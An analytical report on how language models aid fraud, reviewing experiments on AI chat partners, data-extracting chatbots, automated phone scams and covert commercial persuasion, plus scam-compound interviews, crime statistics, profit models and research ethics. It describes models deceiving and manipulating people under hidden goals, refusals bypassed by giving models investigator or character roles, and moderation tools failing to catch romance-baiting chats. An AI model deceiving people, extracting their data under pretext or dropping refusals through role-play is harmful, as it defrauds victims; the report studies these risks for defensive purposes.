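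The requests also differed. The person recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app and used a different pretext. The model's persona had mentioned its app two days earlier and claimed to have worked on it, so installing it was a small favour to a friend. Some participants may also have preferred a productivity tool to a game. Gressel and colleagues could have separated these explanations by randomly assigning the apps and pretexts to the partners.

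The human partners were amateurs with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, when they are trafficked workers, a desperate need to succeed. Participants typically sent 70–80% of their messages to the model. One participant called its persona "almost addictive", and others praised it as a good listener. The human partners may have lost to the model mainly because they put in less effort. That would still matter for fraud, because a model can send attentive replies all day at little cost.

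Another 10 people started the main study but withdrew for lack of time or interest. Counting all of them as refusing both requests lowers the compliance rates to 31% and 13%. In a real scam, far more people would drop out before the seventh day, since nobody would be instructing them to chat for 15 minutes.

When the researchers revealed that one of the partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly guessed which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since nearly everyone who had doubts during the week had decided that the partner was human. Perhaps participants had noticed something odd but liked the conversations too much to care. A fraud victim isn't prompted to reconsider until it is too late.

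The participants knew they were in a study, and a message from the model's persona on day seven mentioned that the study was about to end. They had good reason to think a request from an assigned partner was safe. Installing an app from an official store also takes a minute and is free, whereas the app in a real scam is a fake trading platform, and the victim still has to put money into it after installing it.

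Like the 81.2% figure from the GPT-4 debates, the experiment's result compares a model with people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personal data. The model's prompt contained summaries of what each participant had said, so it could ask after a sick relative or a job interview. Testing the model without those summaries would have shown how much of the trust depended on such details, but it would also have made the model worse at acting as a friend. A fairer comparison might give one model a profile of the participant on day one and let the other learn everything from the chat.

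### Drawing out personal information

A fraudster without a profile can try to get one from the target. In Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, 502 people chatted about whatever they liked with one of 12 chatbots. The researchers had built these from three open models and four sets of instructions:

- **Benign:** chat normally.
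- **Direct:** ask for personal information at every turn.
- **User benefit:** answer the person's question first, then ask.
- **Reciprocal:** answer, show sympathy, share a story about someone in a similar position, promise confidentiality, and ask.

The models refused plain instructions to collect personal data but complied when the researchers gave them the role of an investigator or detective building a profile. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot.

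All three malicious versions got far more personal information than the benign one, which got almost none. More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious version revealed something. Before the chat, Zhan and colleagues had offered people a form that asked for similar details in exchange for a more personalized conversation, and only 24% disclosed any. This comparison probably overstates the chatbots' effect, because participants could easily skip the form but had to keep talking to complete a paid task.

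Trust was a poor guide to how much people revealed. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most data, even though participants saw them as riskier and said they asked for too much. One person felt "interrogated". Of the malicious chatbots, the reciprocal one collected the least data but was trusted the most, about as much as the benign chatbot.

But when the researchers compared what participants had told the chatbots with their Prolific records, they confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbots, four to the reciprocal one and three to the benign one. The totals include false details, so the reciprocal chatbot's disadvantage in usable information may be small. Zhan and colleagues consider the reciprocal strategy the best one for an attacker because it gets fairly truthful answers without arousing suspicion.

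People mostly revealed mundane details, such as their age, hobbies, country and job title, and less often details of their health or income. A fraudster could use a job title or a hobby to choose a pretext, but the experiment didn't test this. The chatbots deceived people about why they were asking, but didn't pose as a bank or a friend.

None of the chatbots had a profile of the person beforehand. The reciprocal chatbot responded most to what people said about themselves, but it also made promises and told stories, so its results don't isolate the effect of that responsiveness. The largest model collected the most data, apparently in part because it asked several questions at once, which some people found tiring.

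### Phone calls from a model

Phone fraud has always needed a human caller, which limits how many people a gang can call. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system that automates vishing, or phishing by voice. One service transcribes what the target says, GPT-4-Turbo writes a reply, and another service speaks it. In the first pilot, the language model refused an explicit instruction to deceive people, so the researchers had it play a character who genuinely needed the information.

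In one test of an AI caller, 240 people played an employee of an invented company and had both sensitive and harmless company information. They were divided into four groups that differed in how explicitly they were warned about phone fraud, if at all. Overall, 52% gave the caller sensitive information, including 77% of those with no warning and 33% of those with the strongest warning. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

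The information was fictitious, so the participants had nothing to lose, and some may have thought that a good employee answers questions. In the American experiment with a fake government agency, human callers asked people about their own lives, and fewer than four in ten of those who spoke to the agent gave personal information. The groups and the requests were too different for a close comparison, but role play probably makes people more forthcoming. Figueiredo and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to the real world.

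The experiment had no human callers, so it can't show whether the model did better or worse than a person. It also didn't vary personal data. The system could use a detailed profile of the target, but the profile in the prompts for these calls contained only a name.

A later study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), played people the openings of scam calls and asked whether the voices were synthetic. The recordings contained no requests, so the study measured whether people could recognize an AI voice, not whether they would do what it asked. Suspecting an AI doesn't always make people disengage, since some participants on WhatsApp suspected one and kept chatting.

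### Staking a bonus on a model's advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran by far the largest experiment on money, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants learned about a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements, either from Gemini 3 Pro or, in the control group, from cards. The cards were one-sided too, so the results show the model's advantage over biased reading material, not its whole effect.

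The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as moving people towards the riskier fund. In one group, they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they didn't mention such tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. After at least five exchanges, participants got a chance to part with some of their bonus. The percentages below come from the counts in the paper's appendix, and the odds ratios compare each model group with the cards.

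| Use of the bonus | Cards | Model given only the goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate to a group that shares the participant's view on the policy | 12.1% | 14.6%; odds ratio 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 14.7%; odds ratio 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Stake it on the participant's investment strategy | 52.1% | 59.9%; odds ratio 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 62.3%; odds ratio 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Give it up for a trial of the supplement | 9.7% | 9.9%; odds ratio 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 11.0%; odds ratio 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

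Only the increases in finance were statistically significant. The policy result may still be a small real effect, because pooling the two model groups gives 14.6% against 12.1%, with a P value of about 0.03 before correction for the number of tests. In health, the model had little effect on spending, and participants found it repetitive and not very helpful.

The finance task is also the least like fraud. The stake was about a pound or a dollar, and it could double, stay the same or lose half its value. If doubling and halving are equally likely, the stake grows on average, so taking the bet is reasonable. The offer came from the investment platform after the chat had ended, and the model never asked for money. The count also seems to include everyone who staked something, even people whose final strategy went against the model's advice. Some participants may have become more confident about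 investing in general because they could ask questions.

Beliefs changed much more than spending did. Among people who had first favoured the other fund, 35% switched after reading the cards and 65% after talking to the manipulative model, an odds ratio of 3.44. The odds ratio for staking the bonus was 1.52. If the odds of staking money had risen as much as the odds of switching, 79% of this group would have staked money, but only 62% did.

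The three subjects ranked in the same order on both measures. For the manipulative model, the odds ratios for switching sides were 3.44 in finance, 2.10 in policy and 1.42 in health, and those for money were 1.52, 1.25 and 1.16. This fits the idea that opinion results can identify large differences in persuasiveness. However, three subjects would rank in the same order by chance one time in six, and the tasks differed in much more than their subject.

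Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to commit money in the policy and health domains, yet fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These figures combine the model groups with the control group, so they describe the participants rather than the model's influence on them. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people are most likely to pay in the country where they change their minds most.

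### Manipulation without a payoff

Fraudsters rely on fear and urgency, but in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, instructing the model to be manipulative made surprisingly little difference to whether people donated or staked money. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when the researchers asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they didn't, yet the share of people who donated was practically the same in both groups. In the finance conversations, the share of people who staked money was 2.4 percentage points higher with the manipulative instructions, which could easily be chance (P = 0.32).

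The researchers also checked whether each cue was associated with a conversation's outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to sow doubt about other sources were associated with more. No cue was significantly related to signing the petition or donating. The model may have used fear or guilt when a conversation was already going badly, so these correlations can't show that appealing to fear made it less persuasive.

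Another model did the counting, and it was unreliable in difficult cases. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with ordinary human raters on only 57% of examples chosen to be difficult. The analysis also covered only the policy conversations, which had little effect on donations.

More importantly, the participants had nothing to be afraid of. A warning about the consequences of a farm subsidy is less frightening than being told that someone is emptying your account right now. The experiment suggests that adding emotional pressure to a political argument doesn't help, but it provides little evidence about a caller who can make a threat feel personal and immediate.

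### Steering people to a sponsored book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American ebook readers to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How participants found their book | Chose a sponsored one |
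|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The results were similar for all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels said they had noticed any bias.

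Choosing one free book over another costs nothing, so Salvi and colleagues then offered participants a dollar to give up their book. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, even though persuasion had changed which book people chose. The researchers interpret this as genuine conviction, reasoning that people who had been pushed into choosing a book would readily have given it up. But most participants in every group preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so an equally good reading is that few of them were very attached to their choice.

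A sponsor would still benefit. If people kept sponsored books as often as other books, about 35% of the time, then about 21% of the persuaded group turned down a dollar for a sponsored book, compared with 8% of the search-page group. A seller can profit by redirecting money that people were going to spend anyway. A fraudster can do the same with someone who is already looking for an investment, a flat or a refund, without making that person any more willing to pay.

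The chatbots in this experiment personalized their pitches on their own, connecting a book to the reader's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often when it was sponsored. The more they did this in a conversation, the more likely the reader was to choose a sponsored book, but expressing doubts about the other books was more strongly associated with that choice. The experiment did not randomize these tactics, so readers who talked more about their tastes may simply have been easier to persuade. The sponsored books were picked at random, and Salvi and colleagues expect that matching them to the reader would work better.

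Commercial models favour a sponsor with little prompting. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites tests in which a gentle instruction from the operator led most of 23 models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. No travellers took part, so the tests can't show how many would have paid. The paper also reports that the most effective of several short user requests cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models. Such a request helps customers who have alternatives to compare, but not those talking to a fraudster's chatbot that offers only one option.

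### Why a warning worked on the phone but not in the shop

The strongest warning about phone fraud cut disclosure from 77% to 33%, while warnings and labels reduced how often people chose sponsored books by less than six percentage points, a drop that may have been due to chance. This difference would make sense if fraud, unlike open persuasion, depends on the target not knowing what is happening, but participants in the phone experiment may also have taken the warning as a hint about what the researchers wanted. If the pattern holds, a model's success at open persuasion could overstate its success against people who have been taught about a particular scam.

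### The comparison that is still missing

| Experiment | Did researchers vary personal data? | What participants risked | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | No | A minute and some space on their phone | That their friend was a model, and why it wanted the app installed |
| Zhan and colleagues | No | Some privacy | That the chatbot's purpose was to collect their data |
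| Figueiredo and colleagues | No | Nothing, since the data was invented | Who was really calling, within a role play |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No | A bonus of up to about £3 | The model's goal, and that the funds, charities and supplements were fictitious |
| Salvi and colleagues (books) | No | A free choice, then $1 | That a sponsor influenced the advice, except in the labelled group |

Everyone in these experiments had also agreed to take part, so the results can't show whether personal data helps a fraudster get a first reply from a stranger. The phishing trials are better evidence on that, and they found a large gain.

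Researchers could test whether the gain persists in a conversation by repeating a study like the WhatsApp one and giving half of the models a profile of the person they talk to. Suppose 46% of people install the app when the model starts with no data. In the Braunschweig phishing trial, tailoring raised clicks by roughly half. If a profile helped as much, the install rate would rise to 69%, and a study with about 70 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a profile raised the rate by only 5%, as in the British political experiments, the rate would be about 48%, and the study would need about 7,400 people per group, each chatting for a week.

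## What do real fraud operations gain from language models?

The experiments so far measured how well a model persuades one person. A criminal organization also has to pay for each conversation, so it can earn more by making conversations cheaper or holding more of them, even if they are no more persuasive than before.

### Inside the scam compounds

Alongside their WhatsApp experiment, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

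The work has three stages. Workers contact strangers in bulk, often with a message that seems to have gone to the wrong number. They spend weeks or months building trust with those who respond. Then they pass these targets to senior staff, who handle the fake investment.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. The paper's abstract gives this as the share of scam labour in general, but the staffing data came only from that division. The other 13% also covered management, money laundering and technology, so less than 13% of staff worked on getting targets to pay.

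All 34 people interviewed about AI since mid-2024 reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers paste in a rough draft and ask for a certain tone, such as that of an upper-class professional, or paste in the chat history and ask for a reply. They also use it to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Fewer than 35% of interviewees described more ambitious uses, such as using a model to let one worker chat with several targets at once. No interviewee described a model that ran the whole trust-building stage alone.

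Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. That may already be out of date, since the interviews ended in 2025 and prices were falling. They also said the final stage was too important to leave to a machine. This reason will probably last longer. The final stage is short and brings in nearly all the money, so automating it would save little on wages, and one mistake could lose weeks of work.

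A reply drafted from the chat history is personalized, but with facts the target supplied. Workers also use such facts to choose victims, so some of the value of personal data comes from selection, as it does with suckers lists. One survivor had to find out each target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations so the team could decide whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money or kept expressing doubts.

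Gressel and colleagues found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the 34 aren't a random sample of scammers. The study also didn't compare teams that used ChatGPT with teams that didn't. The interviews show that scammers find ChatGPT useful, but not how much more money it brings in.

### What victims tell the authorities

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses, 26% more than in 2024, from about a million complaints of internet crime. It also gives a 2025 figure for AI.

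| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

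(In business email compromise, criminals take over or imitate a business contact's account to redirect payments.)

The AI label means only that the complaint refers to AI. The total could include someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading robot" even if people wrote every message. It would usually leave out a victim who spent weeks chatting with a worker who pasted in ChatGPT's replies, because the victim wouldn't know to mention AI. The FBI acknowledges that many victims don't realize how far AI was involved.

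The undercount is probably the much larger error. The FBI says criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, the costliest kind of fraud in its data, using trafficked workers. Every insider Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT daily, yet only 6% of investment fraud complaints mention AI.

Complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $40,000, twice the overall average. This doesn't show that AI doubles what a victim loses, because investment fraud, where losses are typically large, makes up 71% of the AI-related total. Within investment fraud, the averages are much closer, at $145,000 for complaints that mention AI and $119,000 overall. In romance fraud, complaints that mention AI have a lower average loss than complaints overall ($30,000 vs. $40,000).

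The FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Its summary gives no figure for AI, but its data show what drove the growth in losses. In 2024, the number of reports was stable, while the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Total losses rose by only 25%, which implies that the average loss among those who lost money fell by about 11%. In 2025, the number of reports rose by roughly 15% and the loss per report by about 10%.

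Better persuasion or a change in who reports could explain a rise in the share who lose money. An FTC official attributed most of the growth since 2020 to more people reporting losses of at least $100,000, according to The Daily Hodl (2026). Most victims never report, and The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* cites an FTC estimate that the true cost in 2024 may have been as high as $195.9 billion. The FTC's figures include reports from other government agencies, so adding them to the FBI's could count some losses twice.

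In Britain, investment fraud losses rose by 40% to £221.5 million in 2025, and romance fraud losses rose by 23% to £39.2 million, according to Financial Planning Today's *Crooks steal £1.3bn through payment fraud*. But losses from impersonation scams, fake invoices and fake bosses fell to record lows, which UK Finance credits to prevention and customer education.

The increases fit the idea that models help most with frauds that need long conversations. But models should also help criminals impersonate a bank or a boss, and losses from those frauds fell. Banks may have become better at stopping them. Some growth also has ordinary causes. In Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026), which covers payments made through linked bank accounts, firms say fraud is growing roughly in line with the number of payments.

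Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), an annual assessment of cybercrime, says that generative AI has made it easier for criminals to personalize their stories and to target Europeans from abroad. Europol bases this judgement on reports from police forces and doesn't estimate how many victims or how much of the losses personalization accounts for.

### What AI companies can see

AI companies have evidence that victims and police lack, because they can examine how criminals use their models. In its June 2025 threat report, OpenAI described banning accounts, apparently based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate messages offering high pay for trivial online tasks. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered romance scammers the use of Claude to write emotionally intelligent messages.

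Both cases match what insiders told Gressel and colleagues about translation and tone. But companies choose which cases to publish, and they usually see the messages but not the payments. They can tell that a scammer used a model, but not whether the victim would have paid anyway.

They may also miss a lot. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting chats and ran them through moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the chats, all for the wrong reasons, such as classing an affectionate joke as harassment. Meta's tool caught 97.6% of fake tax scams but correctly identified none of the romance-baiting chats. Most messages in these scams are friendly. Company investigators can look at more than the text, so they may do better than these filters.

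### What a personalized message costs

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on 4,010 personalized emails in their Braunschweig trial, or just under $0.03 each. About $20 went on web searches, and the other $100 is the estimated cost of renting a graphics card for 50 hours. Each email took 45 seconds to generate, compared with seven minutes per email for the researcher who wrote by hand.

Seven minutes of work costs about 26 cents at $2.25 an hour, the global average wage that Heiding and colleagues use. The researcher's emails got more than twice as many clicks as the models' emails, but they cost about $1.08 per click, compared with 29 cents for the models'. The real difference is probably larger, because few people with that researcher's skills work for $2.25 an hour.

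Heiding and colleagues put their own cost at five cents per email, four for commercial models and one for replacing web domains that spam filters have learned to block. They estimate the expected revenue from one email as

*r* = *m* × *p* × *q*,

where *m* is the payoff from a successful attack, *p* the chance of a click and *q* the chance that a click leads to a payoff. They set *m* at $136, based on an industry estimate. For *q* they use marketing conversion rates, with a low value of 0.6%, a middle one of 2.35% and a high one of 7.9%.

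These numbers can be used to estimate roughly whether personalization pays. In Braunschweig, among people with public information, the click rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for personalized emails than for the model's generic one. With the middle value of *q*, the extra clicks are worth 0.036 × $136 × 0.0235, or 11.5 cents per email, almost four times the cost of personalizing it. With the low value, they are worth 2.9 cents, and the phisher roughly breaks even. So even a large gain in clicks may earn very little if clicks rarely lead to a payoff.

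In Heiding and colleagues' economic model, saving time matters more than persuading people. Human experts and the fully automated tool had the same click rate, but the experts needed 30 minutes per email and the tool needed one minute of human time. Assuming the middle conversion rate and the global wage, they estimate a profit of $1.20 an hour for the experts and $98 an hour for the tool. Both estimates are probably too high because they leave out the work of turning a click into money, which is most of the work in a romance-baiting scam.

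### A worked example

For a fraud with a conversation in the middle, the calculation needs more stages:

profit = people contacted × reply rate × share who come to trust the scammer × share of those who pay × average loss − costs.

In an illustrative example, an operation sends a generic message to 100,000 people at almost no cost. If 2% reply, 10% of those come to trust the scammer, and 10% of those pay $5,000 each, the operation takes $100,000 from 20 victims. Each conversation costs $20 in labour, and senior staff cost another $100 for each trusting target they take over. The operation therefore spends $40,000 on conversations and $20,000 on senior staff, leaving a profit of $40,000.

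The table changes one thing at a time. Personalizing costs three cents per person, as in Braunschweig.

| Change | Replies | Trusting targets | Victims | Money taken | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Personalized first message gets 50% more replies | 3,000 | 300 | 30 | $150,000 | $93,000 | $57,000 |
| Profiles of those who reply raise trust by 5% | 2,000 | 210 | 21 | $105,000 | $61,060 | $43,940 |
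| A model cuts the cost of a conversation to $2 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | $100,000 | $24,000 | $76,000 |
| Translation doubles the number of people contacted | 4,000 | 400 | 40 | $200,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |

The 50% is roughly the gain in clicks from personalized phishing, and the 5% is the gain from using personal data in the British political experiments. Perhaps neither figure applies to this kind of fraud, but the example shows why a modest improvement in persuasion can matter less to a criminal than making conversations cheaper or being able to work in a second language.

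Gains at different stages multiply. If translation doubles the number of people contacted and personalization raises the reply rate by 50%, the operation takes in $300,000, three times as much as before. If each conversation also costs only $2, profit rises to $222,000, more than five times the original.

A gain can also disappear at a later stage. Suppose the senior staff can handle only 200 people. Personalized messages produce 300 trusting targets, but 100 of them lose interest while they wait. The operation still takes in $100,000 but pays for an extra 1,000 conversations, so its profit falls to $17,000. It would have done better with the generic message, unless the senior staff used the larger pool to pick the 200 richest or most trusting people.

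Banks can also limit how many scams succeed. In their foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, say that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. The number of authorised fraud cases across the industry rose by only 7%. The figures cover different institutions and may be based on different definitions of a scam, but they suggest many of the additional attempts failed.

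### Why some scams are obvious

Extra replies are also worthless if they come from people who will never pay. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), the computer scientist Cormac Herley argued that mentioning Nigeria helps scammers, even though almost everyone has heard of the scam in which a stranger there offers a share of a fortune. He reasoned that sending an email costs almost nothing, while each reply takes up a scammer's time. An absurd story puts off people who would have become suspicious later, and those who still reply are the ones most likely to pay.

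A conversation is profitable for a scammer only if the chance of payment times the amount exceeds the cost of the conversation. If a victim would pay $1,000 and a conversation costs $50, the scammer breaks even at a 5% chance of payment. If the conversation costs $1, the break-even chance falls to 0.1%.

A cheaper conversation can therefore change which message works best. Take two invented emails, each sent to a million people:

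| | Absurd story | Plausible story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 2,000 |
| Victims who pay $1,000 | 20 | 40 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $50 | $15,000 | −$60,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $1 | $19,900 | $38,000 |

The plausible story attracts twice as many victims, but with human labour it loses money because 1,960 conversations end without a payment. It becomes the better choice once a conversation costs less than about $10.50. If Herley is right, cheap automated conversation should lead scammers to replace some obvious scams with convincing ones and to pursue people who were once too sceptical to be worth the effort. Advice to look for absurd claims and bad spelling would then protect fewer people.

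Scammers would still need to filter people before an expensive human operator takes over, but a model can do this during the conversation. Europol reports that fraud centres increasingly use voice bots to screen potential victims for human operators. Workers in scam compounds already screen people themselves by asking about their jobs and investments.

### More fraud without better persuasion

In the worked example, cutting the cost of a conversation from $20 to $2 nearly doubled the profit without adding any victims. A criminal would probably use the savings to target more people. The original budget of $60,000 now covers 250,000 people instead of 100,000, which at the same rates produces 50 victims and losses of $250,000. Total fraud rises by a factor of 2.5, even though the model has no personal data and is only as persuasive as the workers it replaced.

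A model could be worse than a person at winning trust and still increase fraud. If only 5% of the people who replied came to trust it, instead of 10%, the cost per 100,000 people would fall to $14,000, because fewer targets would reach the senior staff. The same budget would then cover about 429,000 people and produce 43 victims, more than twice the original 20.

Such growth requires enough new people to contact, which translation helps with. It also requires more senior staff, more bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets to receive the money, and targets who haven't grown tired of messages from strangers. In the example with 50 victims, the senior staff would receive 500 trusting targets instead of 200. An operation could retrain some of the workers the model replaced, but insiders said only the most skilled people get to handle the final stage.

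## How far can researchers ethically measure fraud compliance?

No experiment has counted payments to a fraudster, because running one would mean defrauding people. Researchers measure proxy outcomes instead, and their safeguards can bias the results. Estimates of what criminals earn from personalization therefore all include a guess about how many people pay.

### The experiment nobody can run

The researchers would pick a large random sample of people without telling them about the study. The same model would approach everyone with the same fraud, such as a fake investment, and keep talking to anyone who replied. Half the people, chosen at random, would get a version based on a file of personal facts about them, and the rest would get a generic version with the same sender and topic. The researchers would then measure how much money left each person's bank account.

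Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people who get the generic version pay $5,000 each, as in the worked example of a scam operation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% gain from personal data, researchers would need about 390,000 people in each group and would take roughly $1 million from about 200 victims. If the gain were 5%, they would need about 32 million people in each group and would defraud about 13,000 people in total.

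This experiment would violate every main principle of research ethics. American ethics boards enforce regulations that grew out of the Belmont Report (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1979). Its principle of respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as autonomous agents, which normally means getting their informed consent. Nobody in this experiment would have consented, and people in the personalized group would lose some privacy even if they deleted the message unread.

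Beneficence, another Belmont principle, requires researchers to avoid harm and weigh risks against benefits. A later refund would reduce the harm, but someone missing $5,000 may be unable to pay rent in the meantime, and a refund doesn't undo the shame of being fooled. Justice, the remaining principle, concerns who bears the burdens of research. Although the messages would go to a random sample, the losses would fall on the people worst at recognizing fraud.

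*The Menlo Report* (2012) applies these principles to research on computers and networks. The US government commissioned it partly because of ethical failures by computer security researchers, according to *6.4 Four principles* in *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on digital social research. The report adds respect for law and the public interest, which is relevant to fraud studies because taking money under false pretences is a crime and a fake message from a bank also harms the bank.

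These principles allow some deception. According to the full text in *Read the Belmont Report*, on the US health department's website, researchers may withhold information if doing so is truly necessary, hides no more than minimal risks, and comes with an adequate plan for telling participants afterwards. The fraud experiment would need deception, and researchers could tell everyone the truth at the end, but it would hide more than minimal risks. Researchers can therefore approximate the experiment by lowering the stakes.

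Lower stakes make the results less accurate, though. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz described this conflict in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, for which they simulated attacks on eBay users. An ethical experiment must not put participants at risk, but an accurate one must succeed as often as a real attack would. *More Internet users may be taking phishing bait than thought* (2006) reports their finding that up to 14% of targets might respond to an attack, compared with the 3% that people cited at the time.

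### The dispute over phishing people without consent

*Why and how to perform fraud experiments* (Jakobsson, Finn and Johnson, 2008) explains that researchers can measure fraud with surveys, laboratory experiments or naturalistic experiments. Surveys miss victims who never noticed the fraud, and people in a laboratory tend to look for tricks. Naturalistic experiments avoid both problems because participants don't know they are in one, but some people object to them for the same reason.

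American rules let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. In *Designing and Conducting Phishing Experiments*, Finn, who had reviewed phishing studies for an ethics board, and Jakobsson, who had run them, discussed how boards should apply such rules. They wrote that whether a fake attack harms participants' rights or welfare depends mainly on the security of any personal information participants reveal, in a passage quoted by kc (2009) in *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?*, a post on the blog of the internet research group CAIDA.

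This argument is reasonable for a single email. Most people receive real phishing anyway, so a harmless imitation adds little risk, and a warning would change the behaviour researchers want to measure. But people have interests besides data security, and can object to being tricked, or to a stranger searching the web for their name, even if no data leaks.

The objection to searching for information about targets matters more for research on personalized phishing than for phishing research in general. Personalized tests require a profile of each target, including the large majority who will never click, whereas generic tests need only an email address. Researchers can reduce this problem by using facts an employer already holds, such as job titles, but then they don't learn what a criminal outside the organization could find.

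In *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018), David Resnik and Peter Finn accepted phishing experiments without full consent if researchers minimize risk, protect privacy, let people opt out beforehand and tell them the truth afterwards. An opt-out gives people some control without revealing when the phishing email will come. It probably also removes some of the most cautious people, so the results would overstate how easily the population is fooled.

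People also disagree about debriefing, or telling participants the truth afterwards. In 2007, Finn and Jakobsson suggested that keeping quiet might do less harm, because someone who clicked without noticing anything wrong suffers no distress until a researcher tells them they were fooled. kc called the claim "amazing". By 2018, Finn was recommending debriefing.

According to *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, debriefing corrects false beliefs, addresses distress, makes researchers justify the deception, and lets participants withdraw their data. The article also argues that debriefing isn't enough, because nobody can consent to a deception after it has happened. That is true, and it is a reason to avoid deceiving people in the first place, but it doesn't justify skipping the debriefing.

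The case for not telling participants they were deceived also gets weaker the longer the deception lasts. An unexplained email does little harm, but a friend who vanishes after a week may leave someone worried or hurt. Learning the truth can hurt too. After the WhatsApp study of romance-baiting scams, a participant told Gressel and colleagues, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

A good debriefing can address some of the distress. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* describes a phishing experiment at a Dutch ministry. The day after the last email, all staff got an explanation of the study's purpose and design, how their data was protected, and where to send questions. It also assured people who had filled in personal details that they would face no consequences, which matters when the researcher is working with their employer.

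Many economists reject deception altogether. *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty* describes a laboratory at ETH Zurich whose rules forbid researchers from ever lying to participants, to preserve its reputation for honesty. This protects later experiments as well as the current participants, because people who expect researchers to lie may stop believing instructions. The rule is very restrictive for fraud research, since fraud requires deceiving someone.

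### How recent studies stayed within limits

The secret Reddit experiment showed how badly a study can go when researchers don't ask the community for permission. Czybik and colleagues had far more institutional support for their phishing trial in Braunschweig, but they did not get individual consent. As is common in Europe, neither their institute nor the university had an ethics review board. Both institutions' data protection officers and the university's administration approved the trial. The staff council, an elected body that represents employees, had approved the phishing training and agreed that nobody could withdraw from it.

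The researchers argued that they added little risk, because the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway. This justifies the emails better than it justifies the profiles, since ordinary training doesn't involve searching the web for every employee. They kept the profiles on secure servers, planned to delete them after the study, and never linked anyone's identity to the click results. Leaving identities unlinked protects staff from embarrassment or punishment, but makes it hard to check whether emails with accurate facts got more clicks than emails with mistakes.

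Gressel and colleagues did ask for consent but hid the fact that one chat partner was a model. Their ethics board allowed this authorized deception on four grounds:

- The risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging.
- Telling participants beforehand would have made the results invalid.
- No honest alternative was feasible.
- Participants would get an immediate explanation and could have their data deleted.

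The comparison with everyday messaging is the weakest of these grounds, because friends don't normally follow a plan taken from scammers' playbooks. The researchers seem to have recognized this, since they took much more care than everyday messaging requires. They screened out people in severe distress, set up keyword alerts for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and had staff read the chats twice a day. They planned to pause both chats and make a phone call the same day after a moderately worrying event, and to end the participant's involvement and refer them to counselling after a serious one, but no event of either kind occurred.

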